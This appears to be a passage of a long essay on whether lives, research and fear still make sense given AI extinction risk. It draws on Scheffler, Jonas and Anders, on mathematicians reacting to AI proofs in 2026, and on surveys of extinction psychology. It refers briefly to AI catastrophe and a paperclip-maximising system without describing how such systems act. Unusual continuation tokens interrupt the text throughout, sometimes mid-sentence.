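Johnston thought Alvy would be right if human lives could be worthwhile only when other worthwhile lives followed them. The last generation has no successors, so its lives would not be worthwhile. The generation before it would then have no worthwhile successors, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston compared this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when no new ones join. Only an infinite human future could prevent the collapse, and physics doesn't seem to allow one.

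Scheffler had claimed only that humanity needs a future. Johnston doubted that he could stop there, because a future in which criminal families fought each other across the galaxy, or in which people were fodder for aliens, would be as depressing as no future at all. So the claim seems to require that later lives be worthwhile, which leads to the collapse.

Johnston replies that many good things do not depend on anything later. He mentions eating, dancing, conversation, raising children and helping people in distress now. If a last generation can have these, its lives can be worthwhile, and the chain of reasoning never begins.

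This leaves room for a moderate version of Scheffler's view, in which successors add to the value of a life without supplying all of it. Suppose that each generation's lives have a value of 60 on their own and also gain half the value of the next generation's lives. The total is then 60 for the last generation, 90 for the one before it, and 105 for the one before that. It approaches 120 further back, reaching 119.9 ten generations before the end. These invented numbers illustrate how a near end could make people's lives much less valuable while a remote one makes almost no difference. Every generation's total would be zero only if lives had no value of their own.

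The same reasoning explains why people are calm about the Sun eventually making the Earth too hot to live on, and it doesn't require that they lack imagination. Hardly anyone has a project that needs a billion years. A bridge built this year will have served its purpose long before then, and a cure for cancer will have helped every patient it could.

### Dying with everyone else

In most forecasts of extinction by AI, people would die together, many of them decades early. In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, other people die early but the person imagining it lives a full life, and in his infertility scenario everyone can live a full life. His argument therefore leaves out much of what people fear about AI, which is dying early themselves, along with everyone else.

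A thirty-year-old who expects to die at forty has reason to drop a project that needs twenty years of her own work, whether the cause is AI or a heart condition. If humanity were about to end, nobody else could finish the project either. A researcher with a fatal illness can give her notebooks to a colleague and may find comfort in doing so. Scheffler compares dying in an ordinary world to leaving a party early, but an AI catastrophe would end the party for everyone at once.

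The political thinker Hans Morgenthau described something closer to this in his 1961 essay "Death in the Nuclear Age". As Altshuler recounts, Morgenthau thought that people without religious faith overcome death by leaving something behind, whether a farm or an empire. A nuclear war would destroy these things along with everyone who might remember their makers. Even heroism would lose its meaning, because no historians would be left to record it.

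Morgenthau was writing against magazines that pictured Americans emerging cheerfully from their shelters to rebuild, and he overstated his case. Fame requires survivors, but the value of most good deeds doesn't depend on fame. A man who comforts a frightened stranger has helped her even if they both die that night and nobody hears of it.

Extinction by AI would also differ from Scheffler's asteroid scenario because AI systems would remain. In a footnote, Scheffler considered whether people would feel better if a new species of nonhuman persons replaced humanity. He thought this might be some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history was connected with ours, but he doubted that it would seem as good as human survival. AI systems that had learned from human writing would have a closer connection to us than aliens would. But a system that made paper clips forever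 would carry on nothing that people care about, and Johnston's remark about bad futures would apply to it.

### What a 10% chance takes away

Scheffler's two endings are certain, whereas the extinction that Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon warned about has a roughly 10% chance of happening within ten years. That risk removes about a tenth of the expected benefit of a project that depends wholly on humanity's survival. For example, cancer research with a 20% chance of producing a cure after ten years would have an 18% chance instead. Most experimental drugs fail in clinical trials, yet researchers don't regard testing them as meaningless.

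The loss is smaller for projects that have some value of their own. With the invented numbers above, a 10% chance of being the last generation lowers the expected value of people's lives from 120 to 114. This doesn't count the years they would lose by dying early, which would probably be a much greater loss.

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct. If the value of a person's research depends on whether humanity actually survives, her research will probably have its full value, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it will have much less. It would therefore be misleading to say that her life has 10% less meaning today. Anyone who starts a business or writes a book accepts a similar gamble. Beauvoir's view leads to much the same answer, because it requires only that other people be able to take up a project, and failure is always possible.

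Someone might object that meaning requires confidence, and that even a small doubt can destroy confidence. A man who thinks there is a 10% chance that his wife will leave him may lose more than a tenth of his enjoyment of the marriage. Scheffler does write repeatedly that people are confident in the collective afterlife and take it for granted. But he also says that he takes the continuation of human life for granted even though he knows it could end suddenly at any time. He treats the dangers that nuclear weapons and climate change pose to humanity's survival as reasons to act, and doesn't suggest that they have already emptied his life of value.

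The husband's unhappiness is real, however, and so is the discouragement of people who can't stop thinking about AI. His doubt has changed how the marriage feels to him, but it hasn't made his wife's company worse or their children less worth raising. Someone who feels that nothing matters because of a 10% risk is in a similar position, and that feeling may come more from anxiety or depression than from a philosophical insight.

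A 10% risk of human extinction threatens very long projects more if it recurs every decade than if it occurs only once. Cologne Cathedral took 632 years to build. If the risk recurred every decade, humanity's chance of surviving that long would be about one in 800. If the risk were 10% in the next decade and negligible afterwards, the chance would be about 90%. At the 0.07% annual risk implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, it would be about 64%. Someone planning a cathedral therefore needs to know whether the danger will pass, but members of a weekly choir don't.

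Scheffler's argument begins to apply when the risk is much higher. A scientist who is 95% sure that everyone will die within ten years has good reason to doubt the value of research that needs thirty years. She might reasonably prefer work that helps people sooner, or try to make the catastrophe less likely. But she would have no such reason to give up her friends or leave a neighbour in pain.

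## Is it worth learning or making what machines will soon do better?

Suppose humanity survives and AI becomes better than people at the things they care about. Mathematicians had an early experience of this in 2026, when AI systems solved many of the problems that mathematicians had built their careers on.

A 22-year-old student with a place on a six-year mathematics doctorate starting in 2027 could have several reasons to do it besides money. She might want the world to gain new theorems, want to be the one who proves them, enjoy the work, or want to help other people, for example by teaching them.

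### The theorems themselves

Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 papers with solutions to, or progress on, 372 families of open problems. OpenAI later corrected or withdrew some of the papers. Six weeks after the release, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

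If the student only wants more theorems to exist, she can leave the work to machines. Baker (2026) wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that he had dozens of problems the public AI models couldn't solve, and could easily think of harder ones. But that was in September, before OpenAI's release, and the student would not finish until 2033. Nicola Gigli, a professor at the Italian institute SISSA, expects that people will soon have no role in mathematical research. His essay was collected by Planet Musings (2026), which gathers blogs by mathematicians and physicists.

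Many mathematicians reply that theorems were never their main product. Baker quotes Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, who says that people mostly pose problems in pure mathematics because trying to solve them develops the field. After the Riemann proof, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but still can't explain why. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

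Gigli imagines an alien who gives us a book containing the final theory of physics, in a language no human can understand. He already believes such a theory exists, so he would gain little from the book. He wants people to understand the theory, and a machine can't do that for them.

The student could therefore still give the world one more person who understands mathematics. It is less clear how much the world needs another. Gigli argues that if people stop understanding mathematics, they will soon stop understanding science and lose control of AI. That is a good reason to keep some experts, though mathematicians have an interest in believing it. In another essay on Planet Musings, an anonymous early-career researcher objects that AI already explains proofs very well, so mathematicians can't count on being needed to explain them either.

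Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers the extreme case, in which superintelligence arrives safely and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumental". Shallower utopias abolish only work and scarcity, but in Bostrom's, as *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains, AI could do almost anything better than people could, including improving their own lives. Bostrom also assumes that technology can reshape human nature at will, so a machine might directly give a student an understanding that would otherwise take six years of study. He asks what the point of human life would then be.

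Some readers complain that Bostrom surveys possible answers without settling on one. A more basic objection is that most people's sense of purpose doesn't depend on being needed in this way. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that something would be lost if AI did all the work that makes a few people feel indispensable. But he points out that most people already find meaning in family, community, art and food. This is reassuring about people in general, but less helpful to the student who hoped to do that kind of work.

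### Being the one who proves them

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard on the night of OpenAI's release that he woke his daughter. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) describes a note he wrote for the blog Proofs and Prompts, in which he said every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public had been solved overnight. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture. He compared his group to archaeologists who were slowly uncovering a dinosaur when a rich company dynamited the site and handed them the bones.

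Zaremsky did get the answer, so the lack of one can't explain his distress. He had lost the search and the chance to finish it himself. More than a hundred mathematicians have written for the collection. Those who were upset may have been more likely to contribute, so the collection is better evidence of what some mathematicians value than of how many are grieving.

*Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, by the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm, opens with the Go champion Lee Sedol's loss to the program AlphaGo. They argue that achievement is part of what makes work meaningful and that automation makes it harder to achieve anything. To achieve something, a person must produce a valuable result through skill and effort, so pressing a button that produces the result doesn't count. They predict that as machines take over more of the valuable tasks, workers will be left with an "achievement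 gap".

The main objection is that gaps in some jobs don't add up to an overall loss, because automation can also make new achievements possible. The Harvard physicist Matt Schwartz used Claude to solve whole classes of integrals, then looked for other sciences where the same integrals appear. He has used the method in dozens of projects with experts in those fields. His colleague Matt Strassler wrote on Planet Musings that this would have been impossible before mid-2026. However, the opportunity would be brief if a later model could find and run such projects without Schwartz, which may happen.

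Some mathematicians hope that people will still do the more creative work. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says that the hard part of one of his theorems was finding the right concepts, after which the proof was straightforward. Gigli also thinks his most important contributions were definitions, but he sees nothing in the mathematics he has read and understood, including his own, that AI could not in principle have produced.

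The student's best hope is to separate being first from doing something difficult. She probably can't be first, but finding a proof is just as hard if she hasn't seen the machine's version. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. She meant that the proof wasn't really mathematics, but her comparison also suggests that the student could still be proud of finding a proof herself after a machine has found one. Fame hasn't always gone to people who were first, either. *Math after AI* (2026) notes that Euclid is known more for organising other people's results than for discovering new ones.

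Unlike a climber, who can show that she walked up, a mathematician can't prove that she worked without AI. Gigli thinks that if careers depend on such claims, some people will lie. Honest mathematicians would then come under suspicion too. He would rather departments judged candidates by lectures, interviews and essays written on the spot. A student who mainly wants colleagues to admire her theorems should expect less admiration than her teachers received, even if she works just as hard.

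### Doing mathematics for its own sake

Tasmin Chu, another young mathematician in the collection, grieved more for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on a problem than for its answer. Machines don't prevent her from thinking, but as Tao put it, one can't unhear a spoiler, and most people can't afford to think for years unpaid.

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (1978) defends activities that nobody needs. He defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to hit it with a club, because the difficulty is what makes it golf. Suits imagines a utopia where machines do all the work and there is no scarcity or conflict. He thinks people there would spend their time playing games, and that this is the ideal of existence. By his definition, the student could make a game of proving any theorem by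 refusing to look up the machine's proof.

In a long critique of this ideal, *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2018) mainly objects that Suits never shows which games could keep people going through an endless life of leisure. People would eventually tire of games like ours, and if the games are nothing like ours, we can't know whether such a life is worth wanting. This is a serious problem for a utopia but a smaller one for the student, who needs something worth doing for only a few decades. She has more reason to worry that she would enjoy mathematics less as a game, if part of the attraction was finding out something nobody knew.

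### Why chess survived

Baker and the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds both take comfort from chess, which people still play although computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s. Jacobs writes in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* that the program Stockfish is rated nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. Under the standard rating formula, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. This estimate is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

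Chess is still thriving. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had over 252 million members at the end of March 2026, according to *The Board Report* (2026). Many of those accounts must be dormant, but an average of 9.7 million people used the site each day in the first quarter, 17.7% more than a year earlier. Members played 2.6 billion games in those three months.

These figures show that people can love a game that machines play far better than they do, but not that mathematics will do as well, because chess was unusually well placed to survive. Nobody needed the result of a chess game for anything else, so better machines didn't make human games less useful, whereas a hospital that needs a calculation has no reason to want it done without AI. Chess players also agree to ban computers during a game, and the ban can be enforced fairly well in a tournament hall.

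Chess players also get a new contest every time they play, whereas a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Most of them play in their spare time and don't expect a salary. Hannah Fry, a British mathematician, worries that universities will struggle to justify paying for mathematics departments if pure mathematics becomes a recreation. The comparison with chess suggests that the student could enjoy mathematics all her life, but not that anyone will pay her to do it full time.

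### Does using AI make people enjoy their own work less?

In September, a day after the news that OpenAI had solved a famous problem about fluid flow, a student came to the office hours of Gireeja Ranade, an engineering professor, and said, "I really need some therapy." Another told her there seemed no reason to put in any effort now that a prompt could do everything. Her account, published on Tao's blog, describes only a few students, but psychologists have tested something similar on a larger scale.

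*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one alone, while others had no help with either. After each task, they rated how motivated, bored and in control they felt.

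People who used ChatGPT did better on the first task but no better on the second, which they did alone. After the switch, they reported 11% less intrinsic motivation (interest and enjoyment) and 20% more boredom, according to Fortune (2025). But they felt more in control without the AI, Dataconomy (2025) reports.

This is decent evidence that help from AI can make the next unaided task feel duller. It doesn't show that knowing a machine is better spoils an activity, because the experiments varied whether people used AI, not what they believed about it. The tasks were also short chores that few people would do for fun, and the ratings can't show whether the boredom lasted beyond the session. Still, the results suggest that if the student asks a chatbot for the answer to every exercise, she may find it harder to enjoy the problems she has to do alone.

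### What it does for other people

The mathematician Josephine Yu told Baker that when she does research, she feels in conversation with people who developed the subject over thousands of years. She fears that machines talking to each other will come to dominate that conversation. If her favourite band released an album of AI-generated songs, she wouldn't buy it. For Yu, part of the value of a proof is that another person thought of it, and a machine's proof would lack that value even if it were better.

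In many human activities, it matters who takes part. A child wants her father to come to the school play, and a robot that could see and remember it better would be no substitute. Bostrom considers such ties too, since the Kirkus review of his *Deep Utopia* lists "social entanglement" among the sources of meaning he examines. In his post-instrumental world, these ties seem to be where people would still have the most to do.

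For the student, these ties would mostly mean teaching and working with colleagues. Baker notes that most universities employ so many mathematicians because undergraduates take mathematics classes, and he expects good teaching to count for more than before. The anonymous researcher thinks teaching, mentoring and work with colleagues are now the core of the job. But AI can also teach, patiently and at any hour. Students who already have an excellent AI tutor may want a human teacher mainly for encouragement, or for the example of someone who cares about the subject.

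The same researcher has little patience for talk about meaning, and says the only application of mathematics worth caring about is "to feed my family." Other people also work to feed their families, and superior machines can take that income away.

A student's choice also affects other people. Ranade argues that a society needs to train many ordinary mathematicians to find the few great ones, just as basketball needs thousands of school players for every star. If students stay away because the rewards have shrunk, everyone may lose the benefit of having many people who can think through hard problems. Ranade sees this as a public-goods problem, and it would be unfair to expect a twenty-two-year-old to solve it through her choice of career.

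### If a machine would have got there a year later

Suppose the student proves something new in 2031 that an AI system would have proved in 2032. If only the theorem matters, she has given the world the result one year earlier. Getting a cancer drug a year earlier would save patients who could not have waited, but for most theorems in pure mathematics the extra year would be worth very little. Her work might still have some lasting value if, as Tao says of human efforts generally, it produced ideas that a machine's direct route to the answer would have missed.

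A machine's success in 2032 couldn't undo what the student had achieved in 2031, though, or the pleasure she took in doing it. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, about five weeks before Robert Scott, and nobody thinks less of his journey because Scott would have got there anyway. Amundsen's achievement depended on his own skill and endurance, which Scott's arrival didn't change.

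Whether a machine will solve her problem first matters much more before she starts. If she thinks this has an 80% chance of happening, the hope of being first should count only a fifth as much in her decision as it would without machines. She could reduce the risk by choosing problems she can finish in months, but models may improve faster than she can choose. The prospect of learning the subject or teaching it to someone should still count in full.

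Gigli admits he is not sure he would choose the same job today if he were in his twenties. He also thinks this is the best time in history for someone who simply wants to study mathematics. If the student wants six years of work to end with her name on a famous theorem, she should probably do something else. She has good reason to accept the place if she can afford it and would be glad of those years even if a machine proved her main result the week before she handed in her thesis.

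## Does fear help people respond, or mislead them?

Therapists meet people whose fear of AI has taken over their lives. But the twentieth-century philosophers Günther Anders and Hans Jonas thought most people feared modern technology too little.

### What people can make and what they can imagine

Anders spent much of his career writing about nuclear weapons. He observed that people in the nuclear age have built something whose effects they can't imagine, the reverse of utopian thinkers, who imagine a better world they can't build. A bomber crew can kill 100,000 people in a moment, but nobody can picture 100,000 deaths or grieve for each of them. Anders called this disparity the "Promethean gap", after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humans in Greek myth. He thought people should stretch their imaginations and find the courage to be afraid. He wanted them to fear for the world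 more than for themselves, and to protest instead of digging shelters.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd applied the idea to AI in a 2026 article for Prospect. She was replying to a New York Times editorial that had argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. Mudd argued that people must first feel that the danger is real, and that this is unusually hard with AI. People can picture the mushroom cloud of a nuclear war or the morgues of a pandemic, but warnings about superintelligence are about probabilities and model behaviour. The promised benefits, such as cured diseases and cities on other planets, are much easier to picture. After the Second World War people could say "never again" because they had survivors and photographs to learn from, whereas with AI they would have to recognise the catastrophe before it happened.

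Some evidence suggests that imagination affects how large a danger seems. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, a study of about 170 people who imagined climate disasters, those who found the imagined events more realistic also thought their own risk was higher. The correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The effect could also run the other way, since people who already expect floods may find them easier to picture.

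Many people tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity and then carry on as before. The Promethean gap could explain this, but their calm doesn't prove that they have failed to imagine the danger. Some of them think it is small, and others have worked out that a 10% risk is a poor reason to stop saving. AI catastrophe is also somewhat easier to picture than Mudd suggests, because films have depicted it for decades. Those films may mislead people more than they inform them, since few researchers expect a war against humanoid robots.

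### Should bad forecasts count for more than good ones?

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that fear is useful because people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. Someone may never think about privacy, for example, until she pictures a government that can read everyone's letters. Jonas called this method the "heuristics of fear". He thought people had a duty to imagine the distant effects of technology and a further duty to let those effects move them, because nobody spontaneously fears harm to people not yet born.

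Jonas also concluded from this that when humanity's existence may be at stake and forecasts conflict, the bad forecast should weigh more than the good one. He reasoned that a bold project can usually fail in many more ways than it can succeed, and that technology can quickly produce enormous mistakes, while evolution's mistakes are small and leave time for correction. His main reason was that people may gamble with what belongs to them but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, so even a nine-in-ten chance of paradise would not justify a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

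People can imagine a disaster following from almost any choice, including the cautious one. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised this objection to precautionary rules in general. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but without it humanity might be unable to stop an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, so Jonas's rule, taken literally, forbids both building superintelligence and refusing to build it. In practice people tend to apply such rules to the danger they have noticed and forget the others. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany closed reactors early and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, although coal pollution kills people every year. In 2002 American officials argued that they couldn't wait for proof of Iraq's weapons programme, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. The United States invaded and found no nuclear weapons, and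 the war killed well over 100,000 people.

Jonas's defenders do best to narrow his rule. In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to argue that it makes sense to focus on the worst case only when nobody can give reliable probabilities, the cautious choice leads to an outcome people can accept and care little about improving on, and the alternatives could lead to one they can't accept. The threats must also be realistic, not just conceivable. Under this narrower rule, building superintelligence and postponing it are no longer equally forbidden. A society that waits ten years can still build it later and has vaccines and disease surveillance against pandemics in the meantime, while extinction would be permanent.

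AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions better than others. Estimates of the yearly risk differ by a factor of more than seventy, so the probabilities are unreliable. But a patient who will die within ten years unless researchers find a new drug can't accept a ten-year delay. Jonas could answer that humanity would survive even if many such patients died. That answer persuades only people who think the end of humanity is far worse than the deaths of a great many people.

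His rule also helps little with private decisions, which it was never meant to settle. Someone saving for retirement faces two bad forecasts, one in which everyone dies and one in which she is poor at eighty. To decide which to plan for, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

### Numb to numbers, alarmed by novelty

Psychologists have tested something close to Anders's claim. One of them, Paul Slovic, uses the term "psychic numbing" for the way people's concern fails to keep up with the number of victims. In an experiment published in 1997, he and his colleagues asked people to judge programmes that would each save 4,500 lives by bringing clean water to a refugee camp. People valued the programme more if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the share of the camp saved rather than the number of lives.

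The evidence from a more famous experiment is weaker. In 2007 Slovic and two colleagues reported that people gave an average of $2.38 to help one named girl in Mali, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Another team repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and, in a paper published in 2023, reported no such difference.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are numb to extinction itself. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among the half who first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

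That threshold is still remarkably high. The world has roughly 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who multiplied deaths by probability would set the threshold about 8,000 times lower for extinction than for the city. Even if they would make saving the city the top priority only when its loss was certain, a chance of extinction of about 0.012% would be enough. People needn't reason this way, since a priority also depends on what anyone can do about the danger. But the comparison with the city seems to have reminded them of a difference in scale they had not fully felt.

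Numbness would lead people to fear extinction too little, but another well-established pattern could lead them to fear AI too much. Starting in the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, to find which features made a hazard seem risky. Dread mattered most, and people dreaded hazards that they couldn't control, hadn't chosen, and thought could kill many people at once. They also saw new, invisible or poorly understood hazards differently. *Korean Consumers' Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information* cites similar findings about control from studies of traffic accidents and climate change.

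In one comparison of thirty hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed per year, while the League members also considered how bad an accident could be. Counting past deaths is a sensible way to rank bicycles and X-rays, but it gives a score of zero to any disaster that has never happened, so the experts were not simply right.

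Advanced AI has nearly every feature that makes a hazard frightening. It is new, few people understand it, hardly anyone outside a few companies has any control over it, and the feared outcome would kill everybody. People would therefore probably find it frightening even if it were fairly safe. Familiarity can mislead them too, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may stop being afraid of far more advanced AI. These opposite effects are unlikely to cancel out exactly, so the strength of a person's fear is a poor guide to the size of the danger.

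### Do people think extinction is worse than near-extinction?

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent all future generations from living.

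Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that a recovery would seem plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether things got worse by more between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. They counted people who chose the 80% to 100% step as finding extinction uniquely bad.

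Other participants got altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it sterilized people without killing anyone. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In a fourth, any surviving humanity would eventually live in a world without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put extinction risk first among causes |
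|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Humans become infertile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Near-perfect future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American sample had 855, and the last group had only 71. All the increases among the British and American adults were too large to attribute to chance, except for the Americans' response to infertility.

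Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and tend to forget the lost future. The zebra result fits this explanation well, since people presumably grieve less for zebras and so find it easier to think about the species. The reminder is weaker evidence, because people told to consider the long term may also guess which answer the researchers want. Caring mainly about the victims also isn't an error, since someone who sees no moral reason to create happy people could choose the first step after long reflection.

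The infertility version also bears on Samuel Scheffler's claim that our lives depend on having successors. If he is right, the last step should be by far the worst, because only then would nobody come after us. But more than half of the British participants and seven in ten Americans chose the first step as the worst. They were answering a brief survey question rather than living through the scenario, but their answers give Scheffler's claim little support.

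No other research team appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between 80% and 100%. Coleman and colleagues did repeat a simpler question from the same work, in which 78% of Americans had called human extinction bad. In their surveys, 69% and 66% of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants called it bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

People thought extinction was bad but did not make preventing it their top priority. When Americans ranked eight issues for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A ten-to-fifteen-minute lesson on multiplying a disaster's probability by its harm did not change how highly they ranked it. Neither did the question about the city, even though it lowered the threshold people set. Their priorities seem to rest on something other than the numbers,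 perhaps a belief that people suffering now should come first. These surveys date from 2022 to 2024, so they can't show whether the warnings of September 2026 changed anyone's priorities.

### When a frightening message changes behaviour

A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by presenting a threat. One example is a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. Health campaigners have used such messages for decades, and researchers have argued for almost as long about whether they work.

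In the most influential theory, the extended parallel process model, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive a frightening message first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would help and whether they could carry it out. Psychologists call the combination of these two beliefs efficacy. People with high efficacy try to control the danger, for instance by getting a vaccine, while people with low efficacy try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people may control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

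*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest test of such theories, pooled 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw a more frightening message ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also said that people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't.

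Efficacy seems to help, but messages without it still had a small positive effect on average, not the retreat one might expect from Witte's model. Individual studies have sometimes found such a retreat. In a study of bulimia in the same collection, a frightening message backfired when efficacy was low and worked very well when it was high, but each comparison had only 22 people. The difference between 0.43 and 0.21 also comes mostly from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

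In the same results, messages that depicted a lot of fear worked no better than those that depicted a moderate amount, though only 21 samples allowed a proper comparison. Fear appeals worked about twice as well for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, as for actions they must repeat, such as exercising. If this holds for AI, a frightening article might persuade someone to sign a petition but do less to keep them attending meetings for years.

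It is easier to change what people intend than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people actually got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference. Critics quoted in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* think frightening messages provoke defensiveness and rarely work. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results count against the stronger versions of this criticism, but they don't prove that fear produces lasting changes in behaviour.

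Nearly all this research concerns dangers that a person can do something about, such as smoking, but someone frightened of superintelligence can't stop OpenAI from building it. Coleman and colleagues asked how far different groups could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave governments an average of 5.8 and companies 4.9, but typical citizens only 3.0. More than nine in ten thought humanity could take some action to reduce the risk. People seem to believe that the risk can be reduced, but mostly by governments and companies.

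Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of distance is why extinction warnings have failed to produce a lasting public campaign. In their view, people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly AI is improving, and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. They work for organisations that try to shape public opinion and policy, so they know the practical problem well but also have campaigns to promote. They wrote ten months before Coxon's post, whose huge audience makes it harder to claim that extinction warnings can't attract attention, though it is still unknown whether such warnings can hold attention for years.

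### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 editors at the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Many critics of the AI companies agree. They fear that speculation about superintelligence benefits those companies by drawing attention away from biased decisions, false information and lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

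People who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, rating it about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the last and largest experiment, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, reading about extinction lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the many tests. It was probably due to chance, because the third experiment found a tiny, non-significant change in the opposite direction.

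This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make the public forget about present harms. But the critics mainly accuse the warnings of diverting parliaments' time and research funders' money, both of which are limited. If more of either goes to superintelligence, less may go to biased software, even if voters care about both. An experiment that measures people's answers minutes after they read some headlines can't detect this.

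### Beliefs about how the world will end

Many people already have some idea of how the world will end before they hear warnings about AI. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) examines whether those ideas are related to how people respond to particular dangers.

The psychologists first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people, mostly to develop a questionnaire. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that the questionnaire has 25 items and that the main survey took place in mid-2025. That survey covered 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, Evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or not religious. The researchers chose the sample for its religious variety, so it may not represent the country as a whole. Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime* (2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents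 expected the world to end in their lifetime. Younger people were generally more likely to expect this.

UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists the five aspects of belief that the questionnaire measures: how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural power will cause it, how much influence one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). The technological risks included AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

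| Belief about the end of the world | What it went with |
|---|---|
| It is near | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing the risk as more severe; reports differ on support for extreme action |
| A divine power will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| One has some influence over it | Tolerating more risk; more support for extreme action |
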